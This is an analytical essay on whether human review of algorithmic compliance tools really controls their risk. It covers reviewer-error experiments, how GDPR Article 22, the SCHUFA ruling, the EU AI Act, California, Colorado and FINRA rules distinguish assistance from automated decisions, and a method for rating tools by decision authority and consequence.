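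Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, thinks that requiring human review can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 40 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that policymakers assume people can do this well, while the evidence suggests that people cannot. The requirement makes a faulty tool seem acceptable without correcting it. It also allows the agency and the vendor to blame the person who approved the decision.

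Green would instead put the burden of proof on the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify it and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public should be able to review that justification. The demand for evidence also applies to a private firm's surveillance software, though public approval makes little sense there.

Green's argument depends on comparing a reviewed tool with no tool, rather than with an unreviewed one. If a tool is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and the reviewer catches half of the errors, she prevents 50 wrong outcomes, which is better than no review. But if staff without the tool would have made 30 mistakes, and the firm adopted it only because "a person checks everything", the review requirement has helped to raise the number of errors from 30 to 50.

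A better reply is that people review badly because firms design the review badly. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green as saying that overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review. A firm can change both. The experiment by Sekwenz and colleagues supports this reply, since a different screen raised accuracy from 46% to 74% when the advice was wrong. But a quarter of the participants still got those cases wrong with the better screen.

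The two positions are closer than they look, because both imply that the value of human review is an empirical question. Green mainly objects that institutions rely on review before anyone has measured its value. That objection seems fair for compliance, where few firms are likely to know how many of a tool's errors their reviewers catch.

### What has been measured about remedies

One proposed remedy is to have reviewers record their own answers before they see the tool's. The experiments above did not test this. Gaudeul and colleagues asked participants in advance for their general preferences, but not for their choice in each case. In their review of earlier work, Sekwenz and colleagues say that interfaces that make people deliberate may reduce harmful reliance on AI, but often take more effort and are harder to use.

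Judging first would also show directly how often the tool changes a reviewer's mind. In the earlier example of 400 approval requests, blind re-review could only put that rate between 3% and 17%. But judging first makes the reviewer do all the work the tool was meant to save. At six minutes a file, 400 files would take 40 hours, while a random tenth of them would take four.

Firms can also require reviewers to give reasons. All the participants in the content-review experiment had to do so, and more than half of those given a wrong recommendation still chose the wrong provision. Because there was no comparison group that didn't give reasons, the experiment cannot show whether the requirement reduced errors or how much time it took. It does show that written reasons are a poor way to detect errors afterwards, because two trained raters did not reliably score the explanations lower when the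 AI's help was wrong. A supervisor who reads only the reasons could easily approve a bad decision that is well explained.

Showing arguments on both sides has better support. When the AI was right, the median decision took 236 seconds with this design and 204 with a single recommendation. Over 400 cases, the extra 32 seconds add up to about three and a half hours. However, among participants who saw an overly broad provision suggested, those with arguments on both sides were no less likely to choose a severe penalty for the post.

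The evidence on planted test errors is mixed, and it comes from visual search rather than from people reviewing an AI tool's output. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including slowing them down and having two people search together. Only short bursts in which targets were common and searchers learned whether they had been right worked, and these also increased false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* examines planted targets as a remedy for the low-prevalence effect, which it calls "particularly stubborn". In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people read each scan.

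This last result may still favour planted cases on workload, because one planted file for every 20 real ones adds 5% to the reading, while a second reader doubles it. The firm can also use planted files to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. It can't do this with an ordinary second reading, because nobody knows in advance which files are wrong.

Incentives help somewhat. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when the rare targets earned a higher reward than common ones, though rarity had a stronger effect than reward. A compliance team could give more credit for a well-founded escalation than for a quickly closed alert, but it would have to watch for reviewers who escalate everything.

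### How far this applies to compliance staff

Compliance staff have more training than the public and more at stake than a recruiter working for a bonus of up to $20. But training does not seem to remove the low-prevalence effect, since trained radiologists and airport screeners also show it. In the recruitment experiment, more experienced recruiters gained more from the weaker tool but less from the perfect one, apparently because they were more willing to trust their own judgement. An experienced compliance officer may similarly be the best person to review a poor tool but too quick to overrule a good one.

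Accountability is harder to assess because none of these experiments put anyone's career at risk. A reviewer who could lose her job over a missed case might read more carefully. She might also protect herself by escalating every doubtful case, which would overload the investigators. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, a survey of 380 Indian law students, those who had come across invented citations reported checking AI output more often. This suggests that seeing a tool's mistakes makes people more careful, but the survey relied on self-reports and did not measure whether the extra checking found more errors.

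In other ways, the experiments may overstate how well review would work in a compliance department. The recruiters knew how accurate their tool was and had 12 rounds of feedback. A compliance reviewer who wrongly closes an alert usually hears nothing more about it, and many firms have no formal programme to validate their tools. The experiments were also short. Participants in the content-review study saw one wrong recommendation, while a compliance reviewer may accept thousands of correct ones before the tool makes its first serious mistake.

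The visual-search results are the least certain to apply to compliance review, because reading a file is different from scanning an image. A reviewer who stops after the first page of an account history resembles a radiologist who never looks at one corner of a scan, but no experiment described here shows how often reviewers do this. It is reasonable to expect that compliance reviewers also miss a larger share of true cases when such cases are rare, but not to assume that the 30% figure applies to them.

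### When review may count as a control

Human review can reduce a tool's risk only if the reviewer sees the outputs that could do harm. For a sanctions tool, these are the alerts it clears.

To have a realistic chance of finding errors, the reviewer also needs the underlying records, enough time to read them, and some idea of where the tool tends to fail. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes the same problem for lawyers who must check AI-drafted court filings. Without evidence about a tool's typical errors, a lawyer does not know where to focus, and her signature shows only that a review took place. The reviewer must also be free to reject the tool's answer without being penalised for the delay.

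The firm then needs to measure what share of planted errors its reviewers catch, and should credit review with catching only that share. In a small test, this estimate is uncertain. If reviewers catch 16 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%, and a cautious firm would use the lower figure. The planted errors should resemble the tool's real ones, including near misses. Planting errors also makes them more common, so reviewers may do better during the test than on an ordinary day, which is a reason to keep planting them all year. The firm should also record how often reviewers reject correct answers, since the recruiters with the perfect tool did harm only by rejecting correct answers.

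A measured catch rate applies only to the tool and working conditions that the firm tested. *From Process to Evidence* points out that AI models change continuously and that performance can shift even within one named version. The rate may also no longer apply if the caseload doubles or the tool becomes so accurate that reviewers rarely see it fail. A firm that has never tested its reviewers does not know *c*, and should rate the tool as if nobody were checking its answers.

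## Where the law separates assistance from automated decisions

Several laws distinguish tools that help a person decide from tools that make the decision. Legislators wrote these laws mainly to protect consumers and workers, not to help firms rate their tools, and the laws draw the line in different places. Human review exempts a tool from some of them but does not affect whether others apply.

Suppose a bank uses a tool to score everyone who applies for an account on the risk that they will use it to launder money. In a year, the tool recommends refusing 1,000 applicants. An analyst signs each outcome, and the analysts follow the recommendation 970 times. The bank's procedure describes the score as decision support.

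An override rate of 3% could mean that the analysts read each application and check the documents before they agree with the tool, or that they just look at the score and sign.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies when a firm bases a decision about a person "solely on automated processing" and the decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly serious way. Being refused a bank account would normally be serious enough. The firm may then use the automated decision only if it is necessary for a contract with that person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. According to *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a note by the law firm Bristows, the EU's Court of Justice treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the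 person never objects.

The word "solely" seems to let a firm avoid Article 22 simply by having an employee sign every refusal. Lawyers had long worried about this wording, according to *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a note from the barristers' chambers Cloisters.

The court made that way out much narrower on 7 December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a loan to a person identified as OQ after receiving a poor score from the agency. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but SCHUFA withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied a number and that its customers made the decisions.

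The court disagreed. According to the ruling, as reproduced by the law firm Michalsons, producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person. The court left the German judges to decide whether a national exemption allowed such scoring.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, describes two grounds for the ruling. First, the German court had reported that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Second, counting only the lender's refusal as a decision would have left a gap in protection. OQ could not have used the GDPR's rights to information about automated decisions against SCHUFA, and the lender could not have explained the score because it did not have the method behind it.

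A score's legal status therefore depends partly on what its recipients do with it. Suppose a vendor sells the same score to two banks. One refuses 97% of the people who score poorly, and the other refuses 40%. The vendor may be making automated decisions for the first bank but not for the second. Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* points out that when a score counts as an automated decision, Article 22 binds its producer as well as the lender. The vendor would then have duties of its own.

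The 97% figure looks close to "almost all cases", but the onboarding score differs from SCHUFA's in two ways. It measures the risk of money laundering instead of the ability to repay, and the bank runs it in-house. Because the bank both has the scoring method and makes the decision, the gap in protection does not arise. But the bank undeniably makes a decision when it refuses an account, so the only dispute is whether that decision rests solely on the score.

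Article 22 very likely applies if the analysts merely sign, but the bank has a good argument that it does not apply if they review each case properly. Even then, "draws strongly" is an easier test to meet than "solely", and a court might find that analysts who read every file still gave the score too much weight. In non-binding guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities ask for review by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. A bank would struggle to defend a review that did not meet that standard.

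### What the AI Act exempts

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, starts from what a tool is for. It lists high-risk uses in eight areas, such as employment and access to essential services, and places duties on the companies that supply or use tools for them. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, human involvement "has no effect on the classification" of a listed use, because it does not change the tool's purpose. Human involvement is instead one of the duties that apply to high-risk tools.

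These guidelines are not binding, as the European Commission notes, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They were still a draft in mid-November, according to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026).

Article 6(3) of the Act allows a supplier to exempt a tool on the list if the tool does one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming forms into fixed categories or finding duplicates
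- improves finished human work, such as by clarifying the wording of an assessment without changing its result
- compares finished decisions with earlier ones to find inconsistencies, without replacing or influencing them unless a person reviews them properly
- prepares for an assessment, such as by indexing files or finding the relevant legal provisions.

The supplier itself assesses whether its tool meets the conditions for the exemption, but the Commission wants it to read them narrowly. A tool that produces "a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case" is not preparatory, even if a person makes the final decision. Scoring documents or labelling them "useful" and "less useful" is not a narrow procedural task either. On the four-level scale, the exemption therefore covers some tools that prepare and almost none that recommend, filter or decide.

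Even some preparatory tools may not be exempt. In the Commission's example, a preparatory tool gives an official general references to the law and does not analyse the individual case. A tool that summarises an applicant's file selects facts from that case, so its supplier could not safely assume that it is exempt.

The Commission also treats a tool split into smaller steps as one system if the parts together materially influence a decision about a person, and it applies the same principle to agents. An agent that fetches records, ranks them and drafts a refusal would therefore count as one system, even if each step seems harmless on its own.

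The exemption never covers profiling, which means automated processing of personal data to evaluate things like a person's economic situation, reliability or behaviour. The onboarding score is a form of profiling, so if its use is on the list, it is high-risk however carefully the analysts work.

But the bank's tool may not be on the list of high-risk uses. The closest entry covers tools that evaluate people's creditworthiness. The Commission counts a bank account as an essential private service, but notes that banks do not necessarily check creditworthiness before opening one. Tools that only look for money laundering are outside this entry. They are also outside the law enforcement entry when a firm uses them to meet its own legal obligations. If the bank also used the tool's score to decide who gets an overdraft, the tool would become high-risk.

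A firm cannot copy the Act's classification into its own risk ratings, because the Act sorts tools first by subject and only then, through the exemption, by how much they influence decisions. A money-laundering score can shut people out of a bank without anyone reading their files and still not be high-risk under the Act, while a credit score is high-risk even if a careful analyst rejects half of its recommendations.

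The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, delayed the duties for listed uses by more than a year, to 2 December 2027. One reason was the lack of technical standards, of which only one had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated). Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to count on another delay, because the new date does not depend on the standards being ready. Tools already in use by that date fall under the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though separate rules apply to public authorities. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies.

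### Surveillance of employees' messages

Software that searches traders' messages for signs of misconduct seems to fit the AI Act's employment category well. That category includes tools that "monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour" of workers. In its draft, the Commission reads "monitor and evaluate" as "monitor or evaluate". It also counts adherence to workplace rules as behaviour, and gives "employee risk profiling" as an example.

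The Commission makes an exception for tools that employers use "exclusively to meet external legal or regulatory obligations", provided employers do not also use the tools to monitor or evaluate people for employment purposes. Its example is logging transactions to comply with market abuse rules. It does not mention messages, but monitoring them only to detect market abuse should qualify for the same reason.

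The word "exclusively" will cause difficulty, because firms often use one system for several purposes. A bank might use its system to look for insider dealing, which the law requires it to prevent, and also for swearing, which only its own code of conduct forbids. The second search does not meet an external obligation. If managers consult the number of alerts when they set bonuses, they are using the tool to evaluate staff for employment purposes, even if the bank bought it for something else.

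It is less clear how the exception applies to discipline. A tool that finds a trader leaking confidential information may well lead to the trader's dismissal. If every dismissal that resulted from an alert counted as an employment purpose, the exception would cover almost no surveillance tool, so the Commission can hardly mean that. A sensible reading would separate an investigation into a suspected breach from routine scoring of everyone's conduct. The draft does not define the boundary between them, and a firm that relies on the exception before the final version appears is taking a legal risk.

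A tool that falls into the employment category will rarely qualify for the Article 6(3) exemption. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, notes that monitoring tools that rely on behavioural scoring cannot use the exemption because they involve profiling. A classifier that scores a single message for suspicious phrases may not be evaluating the person who wrote it, but combining those scores into a risk rating for each trader does evaluate the traders.

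How a firm uses a tool can also change who bears the legal duties. A supplier defines its tool's intended purpose in its instructions, contracts and sales material. If a firm buys a tool to monitor for market abuse and then uses it in annual appraisals, the firm may take on the supplier's obligations, because the new purpose makes the tool high-risk.

A monitoring tool that warns only the employee when she is about to email the wrong client is not high-risk. Using a tool to infer anger or stress from recorded phone calls may be illegal, because the Act has banned emotion recognition at work since February 2025, with limited exceptions.

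### California and Colorado

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22, but California regulates what it calls automated decision-making technology. The board of the California Privacy Protection Agency unanimously approved the rules in July 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026, the date projected in Lowenstein Sandler's *Automated Decision Making Under the Microscope*. Firms that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the duties specific to it, which include notifying the people affected and, for some decisions, giving them a way to appeal.

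The rules cover technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially" replaces it, meaning the firm uses the output "without human involvement". Under the conditions for human involvement quoted in Faegre Drinker (2025), the reviewer must know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision. The reviewer must also analyse the output together with other relevant information and have the authority to change the outcome.

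This definition is narrower than those in some earlier drafts, and Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* describes human involvement as an exception to it. Some businesses still thought the definitions were too broad. In *FSOR Appendix B*, its collected replies to comments, the California Privacy Protection Agency rejected a complaint that the definitions covered tools outside its authority.

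The conditions are more useful than the word "solely" because a firm can check each of them. An analyst who sees only a score and a sign-off button fails the second condition, because she has no other information to analyse. An analyst who can escalate a case but cannot approve an account herself fails the third. None of the conditions depends on how often an analyst disagrees with the tool, so a bank with careful reviewers could follow 97% of the recommendations, or even all, and the rules on solely automated decisions would still not apply.

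The rules apply only to significant decisions. According to PYMNTS, a payments news site, these include decisions to provide or deny financial or lending services and decisions about employment and pay. Refusing someone a bank account looks like an obvious case.

In practice, the rules will often not apply to the onboarding score. They rest on the California Consumer Privacy Act, which exempts personal information that a firm collects or processes under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the main federal law on financial privacy. That law covers what people tell a bank when they apply for an account for personal or family use. The score uses mostly this kind of data, so it is probably exempt, even if the analysts sign without reading anything.

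The exemption applies to the data rather than to the bank, so it does not cover information about the bank's employees. The state's rules could apply if the bank dismissed a California trader because of a surveillance score that no qualified person had reviewed. An American bank may therefore face more risk under these rules from how it monitors staff than from how it treats customers.

Colorado uses a lower threshold. Its new AI law, SB 26-189, applies where automated tools "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026 to replace the state's 2024 AI Act. The new law focuses on transparency and consumer rights and drops the old requirement for impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing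 Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

A score that analysts follow in 97% of cases probably materially influences the outcome, even if they read every file. Careful review would help the bank much less in Colorado than in California, provided Colorado's law covers the bank and treats refusing an account as a consequential decision.

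### A duty with no threshold

FINRA's rules do not separate assistance from automated decisions. Greenberg Traurig's *Providing Useful Tools FINRA Releases Its 2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) quotes FINRA's statement that its rules are "intended to be technologically neutral". Rule 3110's duty of supervision would apply to a broker-dealer that used the onboarding score, whether the tool fetched documents or refused customers on its own.

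Buying the tool from a vendor would not change this. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) reports that FINRA expects the supervisory system to cover all outsourced activities. Debevoise notes that rules on communications and record-keeping may also apply.

How much a tool decides still matters under Rule 3110, because what counts as reasonable supervision depends on the harm the tool could do. According to Covington, FINRA's concerns include AI agents carrying out regulated actions without supervision. A weekly check of a few outputs might be reasonable for a tool that fetches documents, but it would be hard to defend for one that turns away customers.

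FINRA's Rule 3110 is binding, while its oversight reports only describe how FINRA sees the risks and what it has found at firms. Singapore's guidelines on AI risk and the US banking agencies' guidance on models are not binding either, though a bank that ignores its supervisor's guidance may have to justify this at its next examination. Some FINRA rules require a particular person to act. For example, a principal must approve advertisements.

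### Why a signature does not settle the matter

The table applies each test to the onboarding score in two cases, one where analysts review the recommendations carefully and one where they only sign them. The analysts follow 97% of the recommendations in both cases.

| Test | Careful review | Signature only | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Arguably not covered | Very likely covered | Binding now |
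| AI Act, high-risk duties | Covered only if the score also assesses creditworthiness | The same | Binding from 2 December 2027; the Commission's reading is draft guidance |
| California's rules | Not covered | Probably exempt because of the data, otherwise covered | Binding, with a deadline of 1 January 2027 for existing uses |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Probably covered, if it applies to the bank and the refusal | The same, with less room for argument | Binding from 1 January 2027 unless delayed |
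| FINRA Rule 3110, for a broker-dealer | Covered | Covered, and harder to comply with | Binding now |

A signature alone changes none of these answers. Under the AI Act, the tool's purpose matters more than who signs. Human review does matter under Article 22 and California's rules, but its effect depends on what the reviewer does. Similarly, the Commission counts an employment decision as the tool's if a person formally makes it but "significantly relies" on the tool's output.

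A bank that wants its human review to count therefore needs evidence of what its reviewers did. It could record which documents the analyst opened, what she checked outside the tool, and whether she could approve an account without asking a manager. Written reasons are weaker evidence, as the content-review experiment showed.

Blind re-review adds evidence about the score's influence, which matters most for the phrase "draws strongly". Suppose a second, equally skilled group of analysts reviews all 1,000 files without seeing the score. If they refuse 950 applicants, the score seems to have added few refusals. If they refuse only 600, the first group refused 370 more people than they did. The bank would then find it hard to deny that its first group drew strongly on the score, even if those analysts read every file.

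The reverse does not hold. If the second group refuses 950 applicants but the first group never opened a file, the score was mostly right, but the bank has still made 970 refusals without anyone considering the applicant. The score's accuracy is no defence under Article 22.

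## Turning decision authority into a risk rating

The laws set out which duties apply to a tool, but not how much testing and checking it needs. A risk rating helps the bank decide that. The bank can work one out in five steps: describe the use, find the tool's actual authority, judge the consequence of a wrong outcome, read the inherent rating from a table, and then give credit for controls the bank has shown to work.

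Suppose a tool handles 1,000 requests a month from employees seeking approval to trade for their own accounts. It clears 600 without review and recommends an answer on the other 400.

### Describing the use and finding its authority

The description should record what the tool takes in, what it produces, and what happens to a case if no person acts on it. Without human action, the 600 requests go through and the 400 wait, so the firm should rate these as two separate uses of the tool. A single rating would either overstate the risk of the 400 or understate the risk of the 600.

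To find how much authority the tool actually has, the firm checks the written procedure against system logs, blind re-review and planted errors. If these show that the tool decides more than it is supposed to under the procedure, the firm uses the higher level. Suppose the people who review the 400 requests open the underlying records in nearly every case and catch 90 of 100 planted errors. The firm can then say that the tool only recommends. Without such evidence, it should assume that the tool decides those cases too.

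This adjustment only goes upwards. If reviewers ignore a new tool, the firm should still use the level in the procedure, because the reviewers may come to trust the tool without anyone noticing.

### Judging the consequence

Three grades of consequence are enough for most compliance work:

- A small consequence is one the firm can fully reverse, with no loss to anyone outside it, such as a day's delay to a routine request.
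- A serious consequence is a breach of a rule or a real loss to a client or employee, limited to a few people and at least partly repairable.
- A severe consequence is one that nobody can undo, that reaches many people at once, or that lets a grave crime continue.

Most tools can make two kinds of error, and the firm should grade the worse one. If the trading tool wrongly refuses a request, an employee waits a few days. A wrong approval is serious because she may buy shares just before a client's large order pushes the price up.

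The grade reflects how much harm a wrong outcome would cause, but not how often one occurs. This keeps the step simple, since a firm rarely knows a new tool's error rate, but it makes the grade less accurate.

### Reading off the inherent rating

The table below combines the two judgements. It is illustrative, and no supervisor prescribes it.

| Level | Small | Serious | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
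| Prepares | Low | Low | Medium |
| Recommends | Low | Medium | High |
| Filters | Medium | High | High |
| Decides | Medium | High | High |

Clearing the 600 requests gets a high rating (decides, serious) and recommending on the 400 gets a medium one.

Filtering and deciding get the same rating because in both cases errors take effect without anyone seeing them. They still need different checks, because a tool that decides leaves a record of the alerts it closes, which someone can sample later, while a tool that filters leaves no such record of the messages it drops.

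A tool that prepares material for a severe decision is rated medium because it can leave out the fact that matters most. A tool that decides small matters is also rated medium, because its errors can pile up for months before anyone reviews them.

### Crediting controls

Next, the firm assesses how far its controls reduce the inherent risk. It doesn't count the reviewer who judges each recommendation, because her role already put the tool in the "recommends" row. Counting her again would lower the rating twice for one check.

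Other controls count if the firm has measured what they stop. Suppose the firm adds a separate program that blocks any cleared trade in a restricted company or in a share with a pending client order. The firm plants 100 requests that deserve refusal among those the tool clears, and the program stops 90. Given the size of the test, the true share of such requests that the program stops could plausibly be between about 83% and 94%.

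A workable rule is to lower the rating by one level if the bottom of that range is at least 80%. The threshold is a judgement, and a firm could defend a stricter one. Under this rule, the residual rating for the 600 cleared requests falls from high to medium. If the firm had planted only 20 requests and the program had stopped 16, the range would start at 58% and the rating would stay high.

Reviewing a random tenth of the cleared requests at the end of the month would not lower the tool's risk rating, because by then the trades have gone through. The review is still worth doing to find out how often the tool is wrong.

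Firms should also be careful when estimating the combined effect of controls. Two controls that each stop 60% of wrong outcomes will together stop 84% (1 − 0.4 × 0.4) if they fail independently. If both rely on the same out-of-date restricted list, they will miss the same requests and may stop only 60%.

A firm should also keep reviewing the credit it gives for a control. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* advises organisations to keep reassessing risks and the measures they take against them, because those measures can become less effective. The firm should rate the use again if it changes the tool or how it uses the tool.

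### Five tools rated

The procedure gives these inherent ratings for five invented tools:

| Tool | Level in the procedure | Actual level | Consequence | Inherent rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy search | Prepares | Prepares | Serious | Low |
| Account summariser | Prepares | Filters | Severe | High |
| Advertisement checker | Recommends | Recommends | Serious | Medium |
| Gift script | Decides | Decides | Small | Medium |
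| Message classifier | Filters | Filters | Serious | High |

The policy search finds passages in the firm's rulebook for an officer working on a case. If it returns an old version of a rule, the outcome could be seriously wrong, but the officer can see the date and open the full document, and logs show that she usually does.

The account summariser condenses forty pages of payments and notes for analysts who investigate money laundering. The procedure requires them to read the file as well, but according to the logs they opened it in only 4 of the last 200 cases, so in practice the tool determines which facts they see. A wrongly closed case could let a criminal keep moving money, a severe consequence. The tool's risk rating therefore rises from medium to high, although neither the model nor the written procedure has changed. The firm could bring the rating back to medium by getting analysts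 to read the files again, but that would use up much of the time the tool saves.

The advertisement checker proposes "approve" or "return" for each draft. A person reads every draft in full, and the firm has tested how many of the tool's errors she catches. Without that test, the tool would count as deciding and get a high rating.

The gift script approves any gift to an employee worth less than $50 and refuses the rest. It contains no AI and can be explained in a sentence, but it gets a medium rating because nobody looks at the outcomes. If the script reads prices in yen as dollars, it will refuse nearly every gift from Tokyo until someone complains.

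The message classifier picks 1,000 messages a day out of 200,000 for people to read. The firm grades a missed message as serious, thinking of traders who move client conversations to private phones. A missed case of insider dealing might count as severe, but the firm doesn't need to decide, because a filter gets a high rating either way. The grade would matter for the advertisement checker, since a severe consequence would move it from medium to high.

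### Singapore's guidelines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, uses a similar method. On 7 October 2026, it issued guidelines on AI risk management that apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026). From October 2027, firms should have oversight, an inventory of their AI tools and a way to assess the risks. The expectations on testing, monitoring and human control follow in October 2028.

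The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) reports that firms assessing risk should consider the potential consequences of poor performance and how much autonomy they have given the system. These two factors nearly match the columns and rows of the table above.

The draft MAS published in November 2025 named three factors: impact, complexity and reliance. It asked firms to assess risk before and after controls, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*. The Straits Times gives consequences and autonomy only as examples, so the final version may well still include complexity.

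The table doesn't include complexity, but complexity already affects the rating indirectly. Planting realistic errors is harder for an agent that takes twenty steps than for a classifier that produces one number, so the agent's owner will find it harder to prove that a control works and will earn less credit. There is also a fair case for adding complexity to the table, because complex tools fail less predictably.

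Rating a tool only by the autonomy it has been "granted" measures its formal authority and can miss its actual influence. The firm grants the account summariser no autonomy, yet the tool's choice of facts largely settles the case. "Reliance", the word in the draft, seems closer to actual authority, because a firm can rely on a tool without ever having decided to.

The firm can also reduce a tool's autonomy, for example by making an agent ask for approval before it acts. Ravi Menon, a former head of MAS, has argued that banks and wealth managers must curb AI agents' autonomy over clients' money (Tan, 2026, *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*). He asked why anyone would give an agent looser limits than they would give an experienced portfolio manager.

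MAS accepts basic policies, such as a ban on entering client information, for uses that are unlikely to do material harm. The Straits Times lists drafting and proofreading emails, summarising internal meeting notes and designing marketing materials as examples of such uses. These correspond roughly to the low ratings in the table. A firm should not treat summarising case files the same way as summarising meeting notes, because a poor summary of an account history can end an investigation.

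Firms that want more detail can use a toolkit published in March 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* records that 24 banks, insurers, capital markets firms and others developed it with MAS. Its operational handbook has a supplement of case studies from financial institutions, and one of its four sections covers how to assess risk materiality, as Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* explains. MindForge, the group behind the toolkit, has also published a handbook for executives, according to Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook*. Both handbooks follow the draft guidelines, so firms that use them should check their methods against the final version.

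### The US guidance on models

American bank supervisors start from the model instead. The Federal Reserve issued its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation on 17 April 2026. It replaces guidance from 2011 and a 2021 statement on models banks use against money laundering. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

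The agencies tell banks to judge a model's materiality by its exposure and purpose. Exposure is how significant the model's output is to the bank's decisions, which the bank can measure by, for example, the size of the portfolio affected. As for purpose, models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements generally count as riskier. The bank then considers the model's inherent risk in light of its materiality. If the bank deems a model immaterial, it may need to do little more than keep track of the model and watch for changes.

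In this rating, "inherent risk" means the risk of a use before controls. In SR 26-2, it refers to properties of the model itself, such as its complexity, its assumptions and the quality of its data. A bank that keeps both kinds of record should label them clearly, because a model with low inherent risk under SR 26-2 can have high inherent risk under this rating.

The bank's highlighting and closing tools show how the two supervisory methods differ. Under Singapore's guidelines, the tools' assessments should differ because the bank has granted the closing tool autonomy and the highlighting tool none. Under SR 26-2, both tools use one classifier and serve one regulatory purpose, so any difference has to come from exposure. The guidance allows the bank to measure exposure by the number of alerts, which makes the tools equal at 1,000 a day each, or by how much the output matters to each decision,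 which puts the closing tool higher.

SR 26-2 also excludes generative and agentic AI, the tools that firms are now adopting fastest. The agencies call these tools "novel and rapidly evolving", but say that a bank's existing risk management should guide its controls for tools outside the guidance. The bank's classifier is therefore in scope, but the account summariser is not if it runs on a language model. SR 26-2 also excludes simple rule-based software such as the gift script, as did MAS's draft. A bank that kept its inventory only to satisfy these documents could leave out a script that decides thousands of cases.

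The gap may not last. The OCC's bulletin on the guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), said the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. MAS intends to consult on agents in 2027. The OCC's framework for examiners already looks at autonomy and human oversight, so it is closer to Singapore's method than to SR 26-2.

The Federal Reserve says that non-compliance with SR 26-2 will not in itself lead to supervisory criticism, but that supervisors may act if poor management of model risk results in unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

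### Rating by function

Some vendors of compliance software put all surveillance tools in the top risk tier, regardless of what the tools decide. The purpose test in SR 26-2 also tends to give compliance tools higher ratings, because almost everything in a compliance department helps the firm meet a regulatory requirement.

Rating by function leaves little to argue about or measure, because everyone knows what a tool is for when the firm buys it. It also guards against treating a surveillance tool as harmless because a person is nominally in charge. It may be the sensible choice for a small adviser with three tools.

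Putting every tool in the top tier works less well as the number of tools grows. Suppose a bank has 20 surveillance tools and 400 hours a year to test them. If all 20 are in the top tier, each gets 20 hours. If only five of them filter or decide, the bank could spend 65 hours on each of those five and five hours on each of the other 15. The second plan gives more than three times as much testing to the tools whose errors take effect without anyone seeing them.

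Rating by function also gives the bank no reason to limit what a tool may do, because a tool that closes alerts and a tool with the same function that only highlights phrases would face identical requirements. The table still reflects function through the consequence of a wrong outcome. A tool used in a severe matter never gets a low rating, even if it only fetches documents.

### Rating by impact

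Industry bodies want risk ratings to start with the context and impact of a use. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for securities firms in Asia, told MAS that it strongly supported the aim of responsible AI adoption. But Global Trading's *MAS's AI proposals "overly broad", industry says* reports that the association thought the draft's definition of AI "overly broad" and objected that the draft implied full governance for low-impact internal tools. The Investment Company Institute, which represents investment funds, called the draft "detailed and relatively prescriptive". IBM, which sells AI software, advises firms to govern by use case because the same model poses different risks in internal summarisation than in credit underwriting.

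Much of this is right. ASIFMA also complained that MAS used "model", "system" and "use case" interchangeably. The distinction matters because one model can have two very different uses, as the bank's classifier does. MAS partly answers the complaint about low-impact tools by accepting basic policies for minor uses.

But impact alone is not enough to set the rating. A missed case of misconduct does as much harm with the highlighting tool as with the closing tool, so a rating based only on that harm would be the same for both. IBM's example of internal summarisation has a similar weakness. The account summariser is also internal but got a high rating, so internal summarisation is not always as minor as it sounds.

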